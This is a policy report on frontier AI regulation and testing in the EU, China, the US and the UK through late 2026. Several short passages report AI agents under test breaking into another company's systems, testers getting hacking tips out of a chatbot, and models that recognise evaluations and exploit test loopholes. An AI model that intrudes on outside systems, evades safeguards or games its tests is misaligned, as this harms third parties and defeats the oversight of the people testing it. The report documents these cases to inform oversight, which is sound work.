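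The European Commission has been quicker with non-binding guidance. Early in 2025, Caputo asked whether the Act's definition of a general-purpose model covered GPT-3. The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, treat models that can generate language as general-purpose if their training used more than 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³, so it would normally qualify. The Commission has been more tentative about agents, describing its regulatory thinking as preliminary and seeking outside help to evaluate their safety.

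The Act also relies on a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A code can be more detailed than a statute and is easier to revise. But it cannot replace the threshold, because its strictest commitments apply to models with systemic risk, and someone still has to decide which models those are.

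### The AI Office

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and order developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

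The staff is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would use the new powers has 36 people. Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 additional people who would start monitoring companies in August. It isn't clear how much these counts overlap. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

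An outdated threshold makes the shortage worse. If tens of models exceed it, a unit of 36 people has roughly one employee for every one or two models. Chloé Touzet of the organization SaferAI argues that regulators should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. A higher threshold would help them do that, even if France and Germany wanted one mainly to benefit their own companies.

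Besides its own staff, the AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But permanent experts are hard to hire. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales, which cannot compete with salaries at AI companies. The Omnibus, which gave the office additional systems to supervise, calls in its preamble for enough permanent technical specialists, but the preamble provides no budget for them.

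The office first used its new powers about three weeks after receiving them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the office's first formal requests to August 24. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives August 29, but that is probably wrong because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on August 26.

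Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Developers had to publish these summaries for models released from August 2025 on, so part of this first action concerned overdue summaries.

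Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, and Christoph notes that developers can be fined for not responding. The title "Simple request for information" is confusing because companies may decline to answer requests of the same name under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The questions followed the summer's hacking incidents, but they could not show whether the office could evaluate a frontier model itself.

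The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves formal powers for cases where they fall short. The Commission enforced its law on large online platforms similarly, opening a case against X within months but issuing no fines in the first year. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement. Two months is too short to judge whether the caution is a mistake.

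### China's faster rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote its rules much faster. Its "deep synthesis" rules, issued in November 2022 and in force from January 2023, required providers to label synthetic content so that users could recognize it. In April 2023, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI more broadly. The resulting Interim Measures took effect on August 15.

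Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, considers China's deep synthesis rules a striking case of rapid obsolescence. Part of his evidence is that few people outside Chinese regulation use the term "deep synthesis", which the regulator replaced with "generative AI" in its next set of rules. That is weak evidence, since a duty to label synthetic content can remain useful whatever the technology is called. He argues more convincingly that the rules were too basic to deal with the effects of a technology that millions of people suddenly used. The regulator issued new rules soon afterwards, which suggests that it saw the gap too.

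The form of the rules was probably a large part of why the CAC could move quickly. It issued both sets jointly with other government bodies, whereas the EU needed agreement between its Parliament and member states. The CAC had also just finished regulating a closely related technology. But even when rules don't require legislation, they change quickly only if officials decide to act. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without new legislation, but more than eight months after its plan to brief governments became public, it still had not committed to doing so.

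China's timetable left little room for consultation. The measures took effect only four months after the draft, and in that time companies had to comment and prepare while the regulator made revisions. The EU spent twice as long on the Omnibus, a set of amendments to an existing law. In one round of those negotiations, 21 governments submitted written comments, and the European Central Bank and two advisory committees gave opinions. This gave affected groups more chances to find mistakes, but consultation can be shorter. The Commission's public consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models lasted one month.

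China wrote its rules faster than the EU did, but Neuillé notes that some of them are more specific about providers' duties. The weakness of the Chinese rules was their scope, because the regulator wrote the first set before it knew how people would use chatbots. Calling the second set "interim" made it easier to correct, in line with Collingridge's advice, but it left companies less certain about what they would have to do later.

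The deep synthesis rules had been in force for only seven months when the broader measures took effect. The broader measures appear to have lasted longer, as Neuillé mentions no replacement 17 months after they took effect. However, a rule's survival is poor evidence that it works. The EU's high-risk duties have also survived since 2021, but the first will not apply until more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

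## Congress, the White House and the American states

In December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, although three states had passed their own. People usually blame the delay on members of Congress who don't understand AI, on slow procedure, or on disagreement about what the law should do. If ignorance were the main cause, Congress would have few workable bills. If procedure were, bills with broad support would be waiting to be considered. If disagreement were, well-drafted bills would lack the votes to pass.

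### What Congress knows

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. The office produced roughly 750 studies before a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, when it had about 140 permanent staff and cost around $20 million a year. Other bodies now do part of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, set up a science and technology team in 2019.

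Losing OTA probably left Congress less well informed, but Congress was slow to update laws even when it had the office. The 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives, one of Marchant's examples of an outdated law, stayed in force until a year after OTA closed.

Some lawmakers openly say they lack expertise. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He was arguing that any regulation should be a partnership with the industry, a policy he already favored, so his remark is not a measure of what members know.

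Other members of Congress know a good deal about AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in the field. In June 2026, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or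 acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

The legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, though he opposes passing it unchanged. He finds that it leaves unclear what happens when a developer ignores an auditor's advice, and that it protects too few whistleblowers. These are ordinary problems of legal drafting and bargaining, and technical training for members of Congress would not have prevented them. He also notes that the drafters took some provisions almost word for word from California's law, which shows that a legislature can borrow expertise it lacks.

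Most of the 435 members of the House could not have written this draft, but they do not need to, because Congress relies on small groups of specialists to write bills on most subjects. Ignorance may still affect how the other members vote, but it does not explain why there is no law when a detailed draft exists.

### Why three states acted first

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027. By the middle of 2026, Illinois had passed a third law, SB 315. All three require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits.

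Party control is a better explanation than expertise for why the states moved faster than Congress. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states. Bullock estimates that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity and expertise than state governments, so the states should have been slower if a lack of expertise were the main cause of delay. Newsom's veto shows that members of the same party can disagree, but California took only a year to pass a version he would sign.

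The states' limited capacity restricts what their laws can achieve. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices only in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to require more. New York gave its financial regulator some power to write detailed rules, but the regulator has little experience with software companies on the other side of the country.

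Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them. The companies choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. His forecast is plausible but untested, since he made it before the audits began. The federal draft would let a government agency license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. An earlier California bill, SB 813, also relied on private bodies, which would have certified developers.

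### The fight over who makes the rules

The hardest dispute in Congress has been over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Supporters want companies to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Opponents fear that Congress would block state laws and put little in their place.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). That November, President Donald Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). A second attempt to block state AI laws, through the annual defense bill, also failed. In December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

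The June 2026 draft, the third attempt, was narrower. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Bullock points out that no existing preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody could be sure which state laws would survive. He would have accepted federal safety rules that replaced only the three state safety laws.

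More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that a freeze would leave states unable to respond while AI was advancing quickly.

The measured trends partly support that argument, since task length would grow about 35-fold during a three-year freeze even if it doubled only every seven months. However, the draft would have let the Commerce Department update many of the federal requirements without a new law. Moving details from statutes to agency rules solves the pacing problem only if the agency is willing to use its power. Bullock doubted that it would be under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

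The audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date makes Congress revisit a law, which could prevent the neglect that Marchant describes. But if Congress could not agree on a renewal, states that had left regulation to the federal government would have to start again.

The draft divided both parties. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the day it was released. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, agreed that regulation was urgent but said a sponsor has to "build a consensus". He planned to have a different framework ready by the end of the year, to use once Democrats controlled the House. Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but wanted the bill to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee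 rather than from Obernolte.

Lieu had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, so he was familiar with the subject. His party expected to have more power within months, which gave it a reason to wait. Faster procedures would not remove this kind of delay, even though it can look like slowness from outside.

### Eight committees and an election recess

Procedure slowed the bill down. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, so its drafters split most of it into 11 smaller bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills it had received, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

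Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its main requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

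Writing the bill was quick by comparison. Trahan has said that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks persuaded her to support federal legislation. The draft appeared about eight weeks after Anthropic announced that model, and the FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks after the draft. Obernolte had already been working on the subject for months. Even so, Congress can write a bill in response to a new danger in less time than the fastest measured trends take to double. Passing a bill takes longer. Any bill that Congress has not passed expires when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, more than five months after the FRONTIER Act's introduction.

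Procedure slows some bills more than others. The Senate quickly rejected the ten-year ban on state laws once almost everyone agreed. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only step Congress could plausibly take before the November elections. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that includes protections for customers affected by data centers. Committees and calendars delay a bill most when its opponents can use them, and a bill that must pass through eight committees can be stopped in any of them.

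### A president who can act faster

The White House can issue an order without a vote. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some senior officials considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. Trump chose a lighter approach. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing but includes some national-security measures. Bullock, evidently describing the same order, says it sets up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models for attack skills before release.

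On June 12, the administration nevertheless used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, imposed without due process under powers that lawmakers had not designed for AI.

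The order and the ban show that the executive branch can act within days or weeks, but also that speed is a poor standard by itself. A company could not have learned from the published policy that the government might block its model, or how to avoid that. Bullock thinks the ban may have been justified, but he considers it a serious problem that the government was apparently surprised and had to improvise. A statute written in advance would let officials act just as fast with clearer powers.

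In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their own agents had reached outside organizations. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack for roughly a week. Better-informed legislators would not have learned of it sooner, because the developer itself did not know, but they could have required companies to monitor their agents and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act proposed such requirements in the same week that the attack became public.

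On September 15, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu signed the letter despite their disagreement in June. But the signers named no single bill, and the House was about to leave for the elections. Johnson canceled the last day of votes, which started the recess a day early.

Trump had just dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that he also said the government already had enough power over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China. These are objections to regulation itself, so quicker procedures would not address them.

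On September 29, the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The accord avoids congressional committees and the dispute over preemption, but companies can break it without violating any law.

### Bills to pause advanced AI

Some members want to go much further than the FRONTIER Act. On September 23 and 24, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard reported that both had gone to committees and neither had become law.

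The House bill would also pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Developers could not even fine-tune such a system during the pause. The threshold matches the EU's, so the pause would also cover many models well behind the frontier. The head of the department could adjust the threshold each year, but only after the department was set up. The length of the pause would depend partly on how fast the government could hire experts, which the EU's AI Office has struggled to do.

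Another problem is that the bill's definition of superintelligence could extend a ban meant for future systems to current products. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without authorization. If either were enough on its own, some models of 2026 would already qualify. Some of the bill's supporters might welcome that, but others might not expect it.

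### The November elections and the veto

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the share was 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

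The poll is less useful as a guide to frontier-model policy than it appears, because it combined AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, but many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year asked about regulation more directly. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans. That is broad support for doing more, but Congress cannot infer from it whether to choose audits, a pause or something else.

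The larger obstacle is Trump's power to veto any bill. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

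Winning over four Republican senators seems possible, since several have backed AI safeguards. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and Democrats do not all agree either. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that favors strong AI safety rules, expects Congress to make progress first on narrower measures, such as better protecting models against theft. Members could also add provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defense bill, or call company staff to testify under oath.

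Democrats also have to decide which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee but lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A single committee could keep a broad bill from being split among eight, but creating one would take influence from the people who would have to approve it.

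By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override state laws weaker than the federal one but would no longer block stricter ones. It would also require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models, and to have that work audited. Governments have very little of this information. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. The new Democratic majority made his support less necessary for passing the House, though a bill without Republican sponsors is easier to veto.

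Preemption had been Obernolte's main demand, so the revision brings the bill closer to most Democrats' position but gives up the original compromise. The states may act before Congress decides. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further laws like those in California, New York and Illinois more likely.

On November 19, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It has three co-chairs and 26 founding members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) describes plans to connect congressional offices with outside experts and to arrange briefings soon after a serious incident. OTA might have provided these services,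 but a caucus has no research staff and cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

Better briefings won't settle every disagreement within the caucus. Its members include both Obernolte, who wants a single national standard, and Casar, who wants to pause advanced AI. They could agree on every technical fact and still vote differently. The caucus can help most where members want the same policy but lack the information to draft it, as with incident reporting.

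### Long pauses and sudden bursts

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy tends to change little for long periods and then change quickly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that Congress can pay attention to only a few issues at a time. It leaves the rest to small groups of committees, agencies and interest groups that mostly share a view. Policy on those issues then stays much the same until outsiders draw attention to a new side of the issue and find somewhere else to press their case, such as the courts or the states.

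Nuclear power was one of their main examples. After the Second World War, a few supportive committees and agencies controlled nuclear policy, and most public discussion was favorable. Critics later raised safety concerns with other committees, in court and in the states, and the original group's control collapsed in the 1970s.

Baumgartner and Jones also found that most yearly changes in government budgets were very small, but huge ones were much more common than a bell curve would predict. They attribute this partly to friction. When many people have to agree before anything can happen, pressure builds until it produces a large change at once. Hearings, which need little agreement, should therefore respond to events more readily than laws do.

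The events of 2026 fit the first half of this pattern. Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents brought bills, letters, a caucus and promises of investigations, all of which need few people to agree. Three states, where fewer people could block a bill, had passed similar laws in quick succession. Federal law, which needs the most agreement, had not changed. But the theory cannot be used to predict whether a burst of federal legislation will follow, because it is also consistent with attention fading before a law passes.

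Congress responded mainly to a few dramatic events, although the length of tasks AI could complete had been rising quickly since 2024. This corrects the common picture of law falling steadily further behind technology. Measuring task length more often would help officials prepare, but it might not bring a vote any sooner.

Expertise may matter most once a burst of lawmaking begins. 80,000 Hours expects that overcoming a veto would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. It predicts that many legislators who know little about AI would then join the debate while an angry public watched, and it recommends drafting good laws now. 80,000 Hours is an advocate and its prediction is partly a guess, but the quality of the drafting would matter a great deal if Congress then left the law unchanged for decades.

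## Public testing bodies and expert forecasters

Members of Congress can rely on government employees to test frontier models. The British and American governments each have an office that does this testing, and developers let these offices examine models before release. If governments lacked the expertise to follow AI, the offices' work would probably be poor or late.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at a summit of world leaders in November 2023. The American office opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it is still best known as CAISI. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

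The AISI figures come from the AI Security Institute's website and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The CAISI figures come from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
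| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million |
| Highest pay below senior leaders | £145,000 (about $195,000) | – |
| Access to models before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to give developers orders | None | None |

### What the testers can do

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows what a small office can find out. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. The testers had chosen their benchmarks in advance, and two were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on those two.

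CAISI used a formula much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine the results. On the resulting scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, so its odds were about 14 times as high. On several math and science benchmarks, though, the two models scored almost the same.

The result suited CAISI's superiors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. But CAISI published its method, and its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was less favorable to American AI. It found that another downloadable Chinese model, released in June, matched the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Officials need figures like this to estimate how soon anyone will be able to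 download a model with dangerous skills.

AISI has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In the spring of 2026, its staff took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. It published its results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments cannot keep up with AI. The two offices do have serious shortages, and not only of skilled people.

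### People and money

Government pay is far below what AI companies offer, but AISI has hired people from OpenAI and Google. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment work at OpenAI and argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI struggles to recruit people who could easily earn more elsewhere. He may be right, but funding seems to be the tighter limit. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of three consecutive years. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams, and none was hiring.

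A House bill would double CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much. He said nobody could yet know the right amount, while Transformer points to a House rule that capped the funding at $20 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for AISI in October. That is nearly two years' worth of AISI's existing budget.

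A government can have good testers in one office and still be poorly informed elsewhere. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies responsible for finance, food or energy also need computer scientists to work alongside their lawyers. They do not measure the shortage, and both work for Norm Ai, which, judging by its name, may have a stake in the subject. Their argument is still plausible, since the EU unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models has only 36 people.

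### Access to what companies know

Both offices can test a model only if its developer agrees, and a developer that has agreed to one test can refuse later ones. Leading companies do cooperate, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

Access to a finished model also reveals little about how the company made it or what it will make next. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained, but AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Companies may be sharing some of their methods while withholding the details of training, but either way they choose what to share.

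The think tank IFP describes how the shortage of information and the shortage of people make each other worse. Companies keep much of what they know secret for competitive reasons. Experts outside government know some of the rest, but too few are available to brief officials, so briefings are infrequent and tend to be too general to answer specific questions about security.

A foreign government may also need Washington's cooperation for access to models, as the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That suggests even a well-funded institute cannot count on getting access through its own agreements with companies.

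Some of the missing knowledge does not exist yet. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to check how safely they act. Earlier tests might look only at whether an agent booked the right flight, so the agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. A tester would find that mistake only by examining every step.

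### Findings without authority

CAISI had some information about Anthropic's models before the June export controls, but it had little effect on the decision. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested the blocked model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and nobody in the government was legally required to listen to CAISI.

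CAISI's position was already weak. In April, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and by November the office still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference, while others think the connection could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

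AISI has no regulatory power either, but it has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI can use these connections to warn the right people quickly, but the connections do not oblige a company to fix anything, and they could weaken when the people in those jobs change.

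An office that cannot give orders can still influence companies by publishing its findings. In June, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing public model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press later went too far in reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, because NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment in July and afterward announced CAISI's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

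The GLM-5.2 assessment concerned a Chinese model that was already public. Restrictions on publication matter more for unreleased American models, which outsiders cannot test. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report on a model's attack capabilities could help attackers. AISI also keeps much of its work private. But the White House has been secretive about procedure too. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on it in September.

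Larger budgets would let both offices test more models, but would not give them the right to see a company's internal results. More money also would not have made the White House give CAISI's tests more weight in June.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments without a testing office can turn to the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders commissioned at the 2023 summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and staff at AISI and the Quebec research institute Mila run its secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026.

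More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of each part. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations then reviews the combined draft, as do senior researchers, companies and civil-society groups. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations. Governments on opposite sides of a dispute can therefore use the same summary of the evidence, but the reviews take time.

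Bengio and his team decided that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, and in October 2025 they began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. AI progress soon after the second edition supports that decision. They wrote in that edition that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By May, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80 percent of the time took people about 3.1 hours. If "reliably" also means 80 percent, the half-hour figure was too low by a factor of about six within three months.

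The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Policymakers who act early may commit themselves to measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. It also warns that policymakers can underestimate what AI can do or overreact to advances that have no practical effect. Someone who dismissed Mythos Preview as marketing could have underestimated AI, and someone who read only the headlines about o3's puzzle scores could easily have overreacted.

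More testing will not always settle which mistake is more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Even skilled testers with full access to a model could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

### How well experts have forecast AI

Officials who rely on outside experts also need to know how accurate those experts have been. Some of the best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. Its results for 2026 suggest that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks.

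| Measure | Median expert's forecast for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult contest programming problems) | 14% | 33% |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of the year | About 3.1 hours by May |

The programming result is the less certain of the two. LiveCodeBench Pro adds new problems over time, so the forecast and the 33 percent score may refer to different sets of problems, and one set may be easier.

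The time horizon had almost reached the forecast with more than half the year left. Even if it had then doubled only every seven months, it would have passed 3.4 hours in June. Naam estimates a time horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which would already exceed the forecast.

The experts' forecast already implied fast exponential growth. If the 80 percent horizon was about half an hour at the start of 2026, reaching the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December would require a doubling roughly every four months, which is close to the fast trend measured since 2024. The median expert seems to have expected that trend to continue, but the next models were well above it.

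AISI, which has better access to the models than most experts, made a similar mistake when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

Other forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027, but progress has been slower than the scenario describes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" had moved later, to August 2028, as of July 2026. That question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, so the date could move later even while models improve, because nobody has built or tested such a system.

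The errors may run in opposite directions because benchmark scores have risen faster than expected, while effects on whole jobs and companies have arrived more slowly. That would fit the gap between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's results on real research tasks. However, a handful of forecasts cannot establish a pattern. Sarma and colleagues note that too few AGI forecasts have come due to check the forecasters' calibration, meaning whether things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

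Long-range forecasts are even less stable. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. Yet the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Companies would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long delay. Rewording a question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

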